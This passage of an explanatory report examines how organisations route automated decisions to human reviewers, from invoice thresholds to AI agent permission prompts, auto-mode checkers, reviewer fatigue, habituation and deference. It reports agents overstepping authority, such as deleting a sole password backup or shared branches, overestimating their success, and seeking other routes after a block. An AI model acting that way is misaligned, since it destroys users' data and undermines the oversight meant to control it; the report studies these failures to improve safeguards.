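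A threshold that falls on busy days lets more errors through on those days, which may break a fixed limit like Lonkar's. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a delay would do. An invoice due in 30 days can stay in the queue overnight, so a company should probably keep its threshold and let the queue grow for a while. This doesn't work for a customer who is waiting for an answer in a chat.

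### Learning only from reviewed cases

To use any of these rules, a company needs to know how often the system is right at each level of confidence. It learns this from its reviewers, who see only the cases the system sends them. If the system sends the 100 most doubtful invoices out of 1,000 and 30 turn out to be wrong, the company still knows little about the other 900.

The problem gets worse if the software updates its threshold from the reviewers' answers. Suppose 80% of invoices with a certain confidence score are correct, and the company wants to accept them without review only if at least 90% are correct. There is about an 11% chance that the first ten invoices checked will all be correct. If that happens, the software stops sending invoices with that score to reviewers, and the 20% error rate goes undetected.

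The opposite mistake tends to correct itself. If the first few invoices happen to be wrong, the software keeps sending similar ones to reviewers, and their answers gradually bring the estimate back up. Overestimates therefore last longer than underestimates, and the software ends up accepting too much.

Saketos and colleagues deal with this by using a pessimistic estimate, the lower end of a confidence interval. With a one-sided 95% limit, ten right answers out of ten show only that the accuracy is probably above 74%, so the reviews would continue. The software would need at least 29 right answers in a row before it accepted these invoices. If the true accuracy were 80%, the first 29 would all be right only about once in 650 attempts. In their tests, a version that used the plain average lost feedback in this way.

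Pessimism protects against bad luck at the start, but not against later changes. Once the software has enough evidence to accept a group of invoices, it gets no more evidence about them, so a supplier's new layout could make its output unreliable without anyone noticing. The more general solution is to also review a random sample of the accepted cases. Measure recommends holding back a sample of injury reports for continual reassessment, and Jin and colleagues say that banks' mandatory checks of automatically approved items can supply the same kind of evidence.

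### Choosing 100 invoices out of 1,000

In this invented example, an accounts department receives 1,000 invoices a day and can review 100. From earlier random checks, it knows roughly how often each kind of invoice is wrong and how often a reviewer can correct the error.

| Group | Invoices | Wrong | Cost of each error | Errors a reviewer can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor scans | 100 | 40 | £20 | 25% |
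| New layouts | 100 | 20 | £50 | 90% |
| Total conflicts with the order | 100 | 10 | £200 | 30% |
| All others | 700 | 7 | £20 | 90% |

The department could rank the invoices by the chance of an error, by the expected loss (the chance of an error times its cost), or by review value, which also takes into account whether the reviewer can correct the error. Each rule selects a different group of invoices. If reviewers can also hold suspicious invoices that they can't correct, they avoid 80% of the loss, as the last column shows.

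| Ranking rule | Group reviewed | Errors among them | Errors corrected | Saved by correcting | Saved by correcting or holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | Poor scans | 40 | 10 | £200 | £680 |
| Highest expected loss | Total conflicts with the order | 10 | 3 | £600 | £1,720 |
| Highest review value | New layouts | 20 | 18 | £900 | £980 |

The reviews cost £100 under every rule. If reviewers can only correct errors, reviewing the riskiest invoices saves £200, little more than the £183 saved by choosing 100 at random, while ranking by review value saves £900. If reviewers can also hold payments, invoices with conflicting totals become by far the best group to review, because stopping a £200 mistake is worth more than correcting a £50 one. The department therefore has to settle what its reviewers may do before choosing which invoices to send them.

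The department should also keep some reviews for random checks. If reviewers can only correct errors, and the department spends ten of its 100 daily reviews on invoices chosen at random from those it would otherwise accept, its daily saving drops from £900 to about £820. Over 20 working days, reviewers would make 200 random checks, about 154 of them on the large group of ordinary invoices. They would find one or two errors in that group each month at the current error rate of 1%, and about eight if the rate rose to 5%.

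## What changes when the uncertain output is an action?

Software that reads invoices can set a doubtful one aside and go on to the next. An AI agent that stops to ask about one step often can't continue, because the later steps depend on it. Some of its actions can't be undone. Whether an action is right also depends on what the user wanted, and the reviewer is often that user, who is busy with other work. A confidence score reflects very little of this, so it isn't enough on its own to determine which actions a person should review.

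### Steps that depend on each other

A clerk can usually judge a record pair without knowing about earlier pairs, but an agent's action can look harmless and still be wrong because of an earlier step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. The agent copies individual invoice rows into a file called report.csv and later asks to send it to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and the file name is ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's instruction.

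The researchers tested four approval prompts on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per prompt. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions.

| What the prompt showed | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
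| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two prompts could easily be due to chance. When a violation depended on a link across several steps, reviewers approved 7 out of 30 bad requests with each of these prompts. Even with the best prompt, the volunteers approved about a quarter of the bad requests, although reviewing was their only task.

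### Actions that nobody can undo

ONS could correct a false match at any time before it published its estimates, and Tepping's magazine publishers could act first and check later. An agent can't always do that, because nobody can recall an email that a client has read, and a deleted file may have no copy.

An agent can sometimes choose a reversible way to do the same job. In an example from *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026), a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in a downloads folder. Moving an image to the bin, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is reasonable. Deleting it permanently is much riskier.

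Pochampally wrote 48 pairs of scenarios meant to differ in only one feature and recorded how often ten AI models chose to act without asking. Making the action irreversible lowered that rate by 17 to 63 percentage points, depending on the model. These figures are approximate because some of the pairs also differed in other ways.

Irreversible actions seem to be rare. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined nearly a million actions that agents took through the company's public API, the interface other companies use to build on its models. The paper classified 0.8% of these actions as irreversible.

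### What the user wanted

Two records either belong to the same person or they don't, even if no clerk can tell which. But whether an agent should move a meeting to 3 pm depends on the request. It should if the user asked for the move, and perhaps not if the user only asked for a list of calendar clashes.

People often disagree about whether an agent should act. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios, and all three agreed on only 79. When the request no longer covered the action, the models' rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points, while the students' votes for acting fell by only 28 points, from 81% to 53%. An organisation testing its agent can't assume that a second reviewer would give the same answer as the first.

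The user knows better than any clerk what the request meant, but may not know what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and finds 31 in which the approval prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command instead of its effect on the files. A user can say whether they want to delete last year's drafts, but software is better at working out which files a command would delete and can list them in the prompt.

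### A reviewer with other work to do

Unlike ONS's clerks, whose job was to match records, an agent's user has delegated a task in order to do something else. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) studied 13 million sessions from June 2026 with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The sessions included 761 million calls to language models, or about 59 each, and nearly every call came with an action such as reading a file or running a command.

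At the median speeds in the volunteer study, approving all 59 actions in a session would take the user 16 to 38 minutes. If 0.8% of the actions were irreversible and the user approved only those, they would see about one prompt every two sessions. The comparison is rough because it combines figures from different products, but it shows how much time an organisation can save by choosing which actions need approval.

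### Why confidence alone is a poor trigger

An agent's confidence is usually an estimate of whether its work is correct, and even that estimate is often too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex reviewed finished work on 100 programming tasks and predicted an average success rate of 73%, while the true rate was 35%.

Better calibration would not solve the problem, because an agent can be right that a command will work and still be wrong about whether it has permission to run it or what it will affect. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, gives examples adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user asked an agent to clean up old branches, which are separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only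 the copies on their own computer. Another user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) casually asked four coding agents to tidy a folder of five files. Two of the files were rubbish, and another was the only backup of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents deleted the backup.

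More reasoning doesn't seem to do much to keep agents within their authority. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran agents on 286 tasks, and the agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The rate was 19.3% with little reasoning and 19.1% with a lot. It was 14.0% when agents consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% when they didn't, but agents may have chosen to ask on different kinds of tasks.

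Clear instructions make a bigger difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, went beyond the request in 0% of runs when Qu and colleagues included a statement of what it was allowed to do, and in 17.1% when they removed it. In Pochampally's tests, three models almost perfectly followed explicit written rules about when to ask.

Without such rules, the agent's own judgement about when to ask is unreliable. All ten models that Pochampally tested asked less often when they had to carry out a task than when they judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked 47.5% of the time when judging an action, but only 4.2% when carrying out a task. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause of the drop is unclear, but an organisation would be unwise to rely on an agent to stop itself.

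### A routing rule with four criteria

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests asking a person when the chance of success is below a threshold, the action is irreversible, or the action costs more than a set budget. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) adds authorisation as a criterion, and requires more confidence that an action is authorised when the action is more serious.

These ideas fit the cost rule for record pairs. Let *w* be the chance that the action has the effect the agent expects, *a* the chance that the user authorised it, *L* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of asking. If the two chances are independent, the software should ask when

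(1 − *wa*) × *L* > *c*

Confidence affects *w*, and authorisation affects *a*. Reversibility and scope mostly affect *L*. If the user can undo the action, *L* is only what it takes to undo it. *L* also includes other people's losses if the action affects them.

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy the code for a booking website, and each question the agent asks costs £1 of the user's time. All the figures are invented.

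| Action | *w* | *a* | Cost of a mistake | Expected loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a code file | 0.99 | 0.99 | £0.10 | under 1p | run |
| Edit a code file that has saved versions | 0.90 | 0.98 | £2 | £0.24 | run |
| Permanently delete an old settings file | 0.99 | 0.80 | £500 | £104 | ask |
| Email customers about the changes | 0.98 | 0.50 | £1,000 | £510 | ask |
| Delete a database that other teams share | 0.99 | 0.10 | £100,000 | £90,100 | block |

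If the software used only the agent's confidence, *w*, it would send the code edit to the user first and treat deleting the database as one of the safest actions.

The software should block the database deletion instead of asking because the user may have no right to allow it, which the formula doesn't take into account. Other teams would lose their data, so the decision belongs to whoever is responsible for the database. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) also gives its software three choices (execute, ask or refuse), much like the three groups in record linkage. But linkage software rejects a pair because the records probably don't match, whereas an agent's action can be forbidden even if it would work well.

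If the agent moved the settings file to the bin, a mistake would cost perhaps £2 to reverse. The expected loss would fall from £104 to 42p, and the agent could go ahead. If the user had explicitly asked for permanent deletion, *a* would be 1, but the agent would still need a confidence above 0.998 to act without asking. Showing that its confidence was reliable at that level would take about 1,500 similar cases without an error. Few organisations have that many, so for serious irreversible actions it is simpler to have the agent always ask, whatever its confidence.

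In practice, the software could apply three rules in order:

1. Block the action if a policy forbids it or the user has no right to allow it.
2. Ask if the action is irreversible, changes anything outside the project or goes beyond the request.
3. Otherwise, use the cost rule.

The software has to apply the rules to the whole sequence of steps. If it checked only the recipient of report.csv, it would miss the rows in the file that the user wanted to keep private. Asking a person too often is also a problem. The instructions for *SteerBench-Work* (2026), a test of when agents should stop, specify that being about to commit to an action isn't enough reason to involve a person. An internal, reversible, well-supported action should go ahead.

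### The permission tiers in Claude Code

Claude Code used to ask the user by default before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a second AI model checks the riskier actions instead. In August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that auto mode would be the default for new sessions on several plans. The March account describes three tiers.

| Tier | Actions | What happens |
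|---|---|---|
| Always allowed | Reading and searching files, and specific actions the user has allowed in advance | The action runs |
| Allowed inside the project | Creating and editing files in the project folder | The action runs, and the user can review it later |
| Checked | Most other commands, web requests, outside services and changes to files elsewhere | The second model allows or blocks the action |

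The first two tiers work like ONS's matchkeys, because a rule accepts the case without scoring it. The project tier relies on version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, so the tier is less safe in a folder without version control.

The checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something dangerous. It is instructed to treat anything the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Even so, Anthropic found that when the model wrongly allowed an action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user's consent covered it.

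When the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software hands the decisions back to the user. If no user is available, it ends the session.

This handover depends on repeated blocks rather than on the risk of one action. If the model blocked 1% of harmless actions at random, the chance of it blocking a given three consecutive harmless actions would be one in a million. Three blocks in a row probably mean the agent keeps attempting something the model doesn't allow. If the model allows a dangerous action, counting blocks offers no protection because no person sees the action.

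*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for scientific computing. Agents can read files and edit the user's project without asking, but need approval to write elsewhere in the user's home directory or submit a computing job.

### Approving commands, plans or standing rules

Companies that make agents have reported problems with asking users to approve every action. In responses to a US government consultation on agent security, Perplexity and Anthropic both said it is a core vulnerability that users get used to prompts and approve them without scrutiny. Microsoft argued that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to a person.

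Users can instead write standing rules. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested this with a simulated day in which an assistant took 18 actions, such as sorting email and arranging a trip. Some participants approved each action, some relied on the assistant to ask when it was unsure, and others wrote rules in advance. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Let the Agent Do It?* that the rules blocked less overreach than either other method. But approving each action was not a strong safeguard either, because people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when the assistant asked.

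Standing rules can also be much broader than users intend. In a survey of 16 users for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 said they chose "Always Allow" just to stop the prompts. That option ordinarily gave the agent unrestricted use of a tool. The paper's system limits each permission to a specific boundary, so a user might allow changes in one folder without allowing them everywhere.

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They recommend that software not treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference, because the approvals may only reflect fatigue. They also suggest letting users reject either a single action or the whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that can't delete a file one way may propose another.

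Approving a plan lets the user correct the whole approach before the agent starts, with one decision instead of dozens. But a plan to "remove unused files" may not list the files, because the agent hasn't looked for them yet. So the user should still approve any permanent deletion separately, once the agent has the list.

The question also needs a clear answer. When Pochampally replied "yes" to simple requests for permission, the models went ahead 97.5% of the time. When the question was about timing, they went ahead only a third of the time. If a prompt asks whether to delete the files now or after a backup, "yes" doesn't specify which.

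### What approval rates show about attention

In March, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts. By August, the figure was 97%, but users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. In an invented example, 10 of 1,000 prompts are dangerous, and two users each approve 97% of the prompts.

| User | Dangerous actions rejected | Harmless actions rejected | Approval rate |
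|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 10 of 10 | 20 of 990 | 97% |
| Careless | 0 of 10 | 30 of 990 | 97% |

The 39% figure shows that users don't approve everything by habit, but not that they are better at spotting danger in plans. They may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, and rejecting it before the work has begun wastes little effort. A plan also leaves more room for disagreement than a command that lists the files in a folder.

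The rise in the approval rate from 93% to 97% is hard to interpret too. Users may have become less attentive, or the agent may have proposed better actions. The mix of prompts may have changed, since by June nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. If those rules removed mostly routine prompts, the remaining prompts were probably riskier, which would make a higher approval rate more worrying.

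A better test of attention is to insert prompts known to be dangerous, as Anthropic did in an experiment with 1,053 paid testers.

### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's usage study, published in February 2026, suggests that people supervise agents differently as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns (the time from when Claude starts working until it stops), compared with 5% for new users.

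Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when needed. That is plausible, but people who reach 750 sessions probably differ from those who stop after ten, and may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. The default settings at the time also pushed new users towards approving each action.

Most of the common reasons users interrupted Claude had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, they wanted to add missing technical information or correct something, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. These categories came from Claude's own analysis of the sessions.

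Claude Code also stopped to ask questions, more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and only 11% of its stops were to get approval or confirmation. It was therefore often asking for information the user had and it lacked.

People can watch an action instead of approving it beforehand if it is slow or easy to undo. The reported loss of 48,000 files was neither slow nor easy to undo. Although auto mode is the default, Anthropic recommends that users review Claude's actions themselves before high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business depends on.

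## What do fatigue and habit do to human review?

A reviewer with enough information and time can still approve an obvious mistake. The familiar explanation is tiredness, but reviewers may also approve by habit after hundreds of harmless cases, overlook errors because they are so rare, or accept an answer because the machine has already given it. An organisation needs to know which of these is happening, because rest relieves tiredness but doesn't change how rarely errors appear.

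### Tiredness

In 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of how attention fades. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported the occasional double step. According to *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of the research since then, they reliably missed more after the first half hour. In tests at three laboratories, with about 30 signals an hour, the detection rate fell from about 85% to about 75% at one, and from around 70% to just above 50% within two hours at the other two.

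A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect.

Researchers still disagree about what gets worse with fatigue. Tired people may become less able to tell a signal from a non-signal, or they may want stronger evidence before reporting a signal. Two studies published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions. People may also stop looking for a while.

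A review team can get some idea of whether a reviewer has become more reluctant to reject items or worse at spotting errors by counting false alarms as well as misses. Suppose a reviewer rejects 80% of wrong invoices and 10% of correct ones in the morning. If those rates fall to 65% and 4% in the afternoon, the reviewer can still tell the two apart about as well but has become more reluctant to reject anything. If they are 65% and 10%, the reviewer has become worse at telling them apart. Feedback might fix the reluctance, while the loss of ability probably calls for rest.

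Watching a dial is also very different from comparing records. A clerical matcher makes a decision every minute or two, and the evidence stays on the screen until they decide.

### The ONS all-day test

In the July 2020 test that measured its matchers' speeds, ONS also compared two break arrangements. It randomly assigned the five matchers either to choose their own breaks or to take a 15-minute break every hour, with a 45-minute lunch in place of the second break.

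| | Chose their own breaks | Followed the schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Average morning or afternoon break | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
| Total break time in the day | 1 hour 11 minutes | 1 hour 24 minutes |
| Clusters matched per hour | 19.5 | 36.1 |

The comparison is only weak evidence that the schedule nearly doubled the matchers' speed. The matchers were doing different tasks, and the quickest task went about three times as fast as the slowest. With only five people, the mix of tasks could explain the whole difference.

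The observations are more useful. Matchers who chose their own breaks looked alert for the first half hour and then showed signs of boredom, although they may have looked alert only because someone was watching. Matchers on the schedule thought a break after an hour was too soon in the morning but were glad of one in the afternoon, when they felt tired. After lunch, some slowed down and others sped up.

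The researchers advised a break every 90 minutes in the morning and every 60 minutes in the afternoon, with 45 to 60 minutes for lunch. Morning breaks are further apart because matchers took 10 to 30 minutes to get into a rhythm, and an early break interrupted it. The researchers also wanted matchers to have some choice about when to stop.

None of this shows when matchers start to make more mistakes. The observers thought accuracy was usually much the same before and after a break, but they didn't yet have the accuracy data, and they recommended studying the effect of afternoon tiredness once it arrived. Ten months later, Shipsey and Edwards cited the test in the main strategy paper as research showing how long matchers can work "before accuracy starts to decline", but the test report attached to their paper contains only speeds, observations and interviews.

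Accuracy data from the observed days probably wouldn't have settled the question anyway. Five people each reviewing about 30 clusters an hour for six hours make roughly 900 decisions. If their error rate doubled from 2% in the morning to 4% in the afternoon, their mistakes would rise from about nine to 18. That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

### Habit

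Some early theories of vigilance used the idea of habituation from research on animal learning. An animal that repeatedly hears the same harmless noise stops reacting to it. A person who has approved 200 harmless prompts may treat the next one the same way, even when well rested.

The best evidence from real work comes from code review. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Using 11,429 reviews from seven months of 2025, the researchers compared each person's earlier reviews with their later ones.

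| | Earliest tenth of reviews | Latest tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Asked for changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comments on the code, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

In the same projects, the approval rate for changes written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so these reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient overall. The agents' changes weren't getting smaller either. But the agents' code may have been getting better, and Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of its quality.

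They think habit fits the figures better than justified trust, because a reviewer who had learned to trust an agent would approve more but still inspect the code as closely. The drop in comments is weak evidence for this, because reviewers mostly comment when they see something to fix, so better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments. The stronger evidence is that approval rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the date. If the agents' improvement had caused the rise, approval should have risen with the date too. Even this isn't conclusive, because reviewers gain experience as time passes, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

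The median time between an agent proposing a change and a person reviewing it rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This is probably because changes were waiting in a longer queue, not because reviewers spent longer reading them, so a growing workload may explain some of the extra approvals.

Habit can also lead people to stop reviewing altogether. Of the 290 incident reports analysed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved approval without a person looking, often because the user had switched to a mode that runs every action without asking. People who keep the prompts don't necessarily read them carefully. Only 3 of the 16 people surveyed for *Options, Not Clicks* said they did.

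### Rarity

People find a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. In an early experiment, Baddeley and Colquhoun (1969) showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report any row in which one disc was slightly larger. They varied the share of such rows from 2% to 36%. When these rows were rarer, people reported a smaller share of them and also raised fewer false alarms. People seem to be less ready to report an error when they expect fewer of them.

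The effect can be very large when targets are extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, used millions of trials from a game in which players search luggage for 78 kinds of illegal item. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of trials, but only 27% of those in less than 0.15%. The players had no special reason to care, but professionals miss rare targets too. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* reports that breast screening misses 20% to 30% of cancers, and suggests that rarity may account for about half of those misses.

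Clerks in a review zone are largely protected from this, because the thresholds remove the obvious cases and leave a mixture of matches and non-matches. Even in the 1990 US census, where matches were unusually scarce in the review zone, a clerk in a suburban area would find one match in every 40 pairs. People who audit accepted matches are much more exposed to it. In 2021, ONS's auditors checked 20,000 automatic matches and found one error.

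If the auditors were no better than the luggage players and found only 27% of the errors, the estimate of false matches among all the automatic matches would rise from 21 to about 79. Adding the 146 estimated among the clerks' matches gives 225. Even under this very pessimistic assumption, precision would be 99.95%, still above the target. A company whose error rate was close to its limit couldn't ignore the errors its auditors miss.

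An agent's approval prompts are usually more like the audit than the review zone, since nearly all of them are harmless.

### Deference

Reviewers of AI output usually see the machine's answer before they form their own. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran a randomised trial with 50 professional data analysts to test how much this matters. Each analyst worked with Claude Code for about an hour to estimate the benefit of an advice programme for farms and recommend whether to expand or end it.

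The analysis involved four choices of method, each with two defensible options. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. The agent had to argue honestly and give way if the data clearly supported the other option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. They would have agreed with a coin flip half the time, so 86% overstates the agent's influence, but it was still very large. An analyst was 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it (86%) than when it favoured the other one (14%). When the analysts later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

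Neither option was wrong, so this isn't quite the same as missing an error, and it may be sensible to take advice when two methods are equally good. The trial was also small, and the agent's direct effect on the final recommendation, 17 percentage points, could have been due to chance. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) adds that the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. But the effect on the choice of method, 72 points, is too large for these weaknesses to explain, and a manager would have seen little sign of it in the analysts' own accounts.

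### One dangerous command in 1,053 sessions

An experiment Anthropic published in August 2026 shows what can happen when rarity, habit and perhaps tiredness act together. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

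The testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while auto mode, the automatic checker in Claude Code, blocked 89% of them. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole table.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The checker missed 116 commands, and the testers refused only six of them. Requiring approval from both the checker and the tester would still have let the other 110 through.

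The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. In ordinary use, people reject about 3% of all permission prompts, so testers late in a session refused dangerous commands only about two percentage points more often than users refuse commands in general.

Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the 17% and the later 5% come from different people. Testers who clicked through quickly would have reached their fiftieth prompt sooner, and the late group may have included more of them. Some of the decline could exist even if nobody's attention had changed. The experiment also can't separate habit from tiredness, because a tester who has seen 50 prompts has been working longer too.

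The setting probably made people look more careless than they are with their own work, because testers had no files to lose and could reasonably assume that nothing in a test environment mattered. But people who know that someone is evaluating them may take more care than usual.

The company also had an interest in the result, because it used the experiment to justify making auto mode the default, which lets its agents work longer without interruption. Its announcement doesn't give the number of harmless commands the checker blocked in these sessions, and a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The dangerous commands in the test were obvious ones, the kind the checker is meant to catch. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure from the company of 17% of dangerous actions missed in real use, compared with 11% here.

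Even so, the checker caught 800 commands that a tester approved, and the testers caught six that the checker allowed. The artificial setting is unlikely to explain all of that gap. The experiment is good evidence that people clicking through a stream of prompts are a weak defence against even an obvious danger, but much weaker evidence for any particular percentage.

People do much better when they expect danger. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* reports on a browser game in which players approve or refuse an agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and over 40,000 games the average player caught two-thirds of them. Some players caught threats by refusing nearly everything. Of all players, 35.2% caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands. Unlike the paid testers, the players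 knew they were looking for threats, so rarity isn't the only difference between the two results.

### When more review lets more errors through

If each review makes the next one less reliable, an organisation can send its reviewers so many cases that they catch fewer errors in total. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this for AI agents with a simple curve. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a certain number of reviews, called the capacity. After that, the chance of stopping a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with each review, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

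chance of stopping a dangerous action = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity), but at least 0.2

Turan applied this to 125 agent actions that an AI model had scored for risk, most of them deliberately hard to judge. With a capacity of 50 reviews, the best policy sent 72% of the actions to the reviewer and let through 22% of the dangerous ones, compared with 39% when every action was sent. With a capacity of ten, the best policy let through 56%, compared with 69% when every action was sent.

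The next table applies the same curve to an invented case. An agent proposes 200 actions in a day, 20 of them dangerous. The reviewer has a capacity of 50, and the dangerous actions are spread evenly through the queue. The software's risk score is useful but imperfect, so sending the reviewer more actions catches more of the dangerous ones, with diminishing returns.

| Actions sent to the reviewer | Dangerous ones among them | Average chance of stopping one | Never sent | Sent but approved | Total let through |
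|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 12 | 100% | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 50 | 16 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 75 | 18 | 91% | 2 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 19 | 76% | 1 | 4.6 | 5.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 48% | 0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The reviewer stops more dangerous actions as the queue grows to about 75 actions. Beyond that, the reviewer stops fewer, because the loss of attention outweighs the extra dangerous actions in the queue. Sending all 200 actions to review lets more dangerous ones through than sending only 25.

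The result depends heavily on the fatigue curve, which is an assumption that nobody has fitted to real reviewers. If the reviewer's reliability never fell below 80%, sending 75, 100 or 200 actions to review would let through 3.0, 2.7 or 2.9 dangerous ones respectively, so there would be little reason to limit the queue. The curve also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is especially doubtful because the paid testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in a session.

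The order of the queue matters as much as its length. If the reviewer could see all 200 actions with the riskiest first, only about two dangerous ones would get through, fewer than in any row of the table. The extra cases would do no harm because the reviewer would see them after the important ones. An agency or an accounts department can sort its queue this way at the start of each day, but an agent's user can't, because the prompts arrive in the order the agent does the work.

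*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a more elaborate system, FALCON, which routes each case based on the case itself and how many cases the reviewer has already handled. It might send a hard case to a fresh reviewer but decide an equally hard one itself at the end of a long session.

FALCON's simulated experts become more accurate as they warm up, then less accurate as they tire. On one of the paper's example curves, for a 100-case session, accuracy starts at 90%, rises to about 100% over the first five cases, drops to 85% by about the 38th and levels off near 70%. Only cases that the expert handles cause fatigue. The expert doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh.

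In tests on four collections of images, FALCON was generally more accurate than methods that assume constant human performance, given the same amount of human work. The test design partly explains this advantage, because the simulated people tired according to the kind of curve that FALCON had trained on. The results show that a system can make good use of a known pattern of fatigue, but not that real experts tire in this way.

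The cost rule for document fields leads to a similar policy without any training. The threshold of 0.985 for invoice totals was based on reviewers leaving 1% of them wrong. If a tired reviewer leaves 10% wrong, the threshold drops to 0.895. An organisation would have to measure how its own reviewers' error rates change over the day before using such a rule.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

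Breaks have the most support as a remedy for tiredness. Besides Mackworth's results, *The vigilance decrement* describes a 1958 experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. These were all watching tasks, and the ONS test doesn't show whether breaks made matchers more accurate. Taking ten minutes off after each hour of matching also uses up a seventh of the afternoon. Breaks are unlikely to help an agent's user much, since the prompts are already scattered among other work and the main problem is probably habit.

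There is much less evidence for task switching. The ONS researchers suggested trying it with matchers who lost concentration in the afternoon, but they didn't test it. It might work the way Mackworth's telephone call did. But the same matchers needed time to get going and sped up when consecutive cases were alike, so frequent switching could slow them down. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating code reviewers so that no one person handles too many of an agent's changes, but they haven't tested that either.

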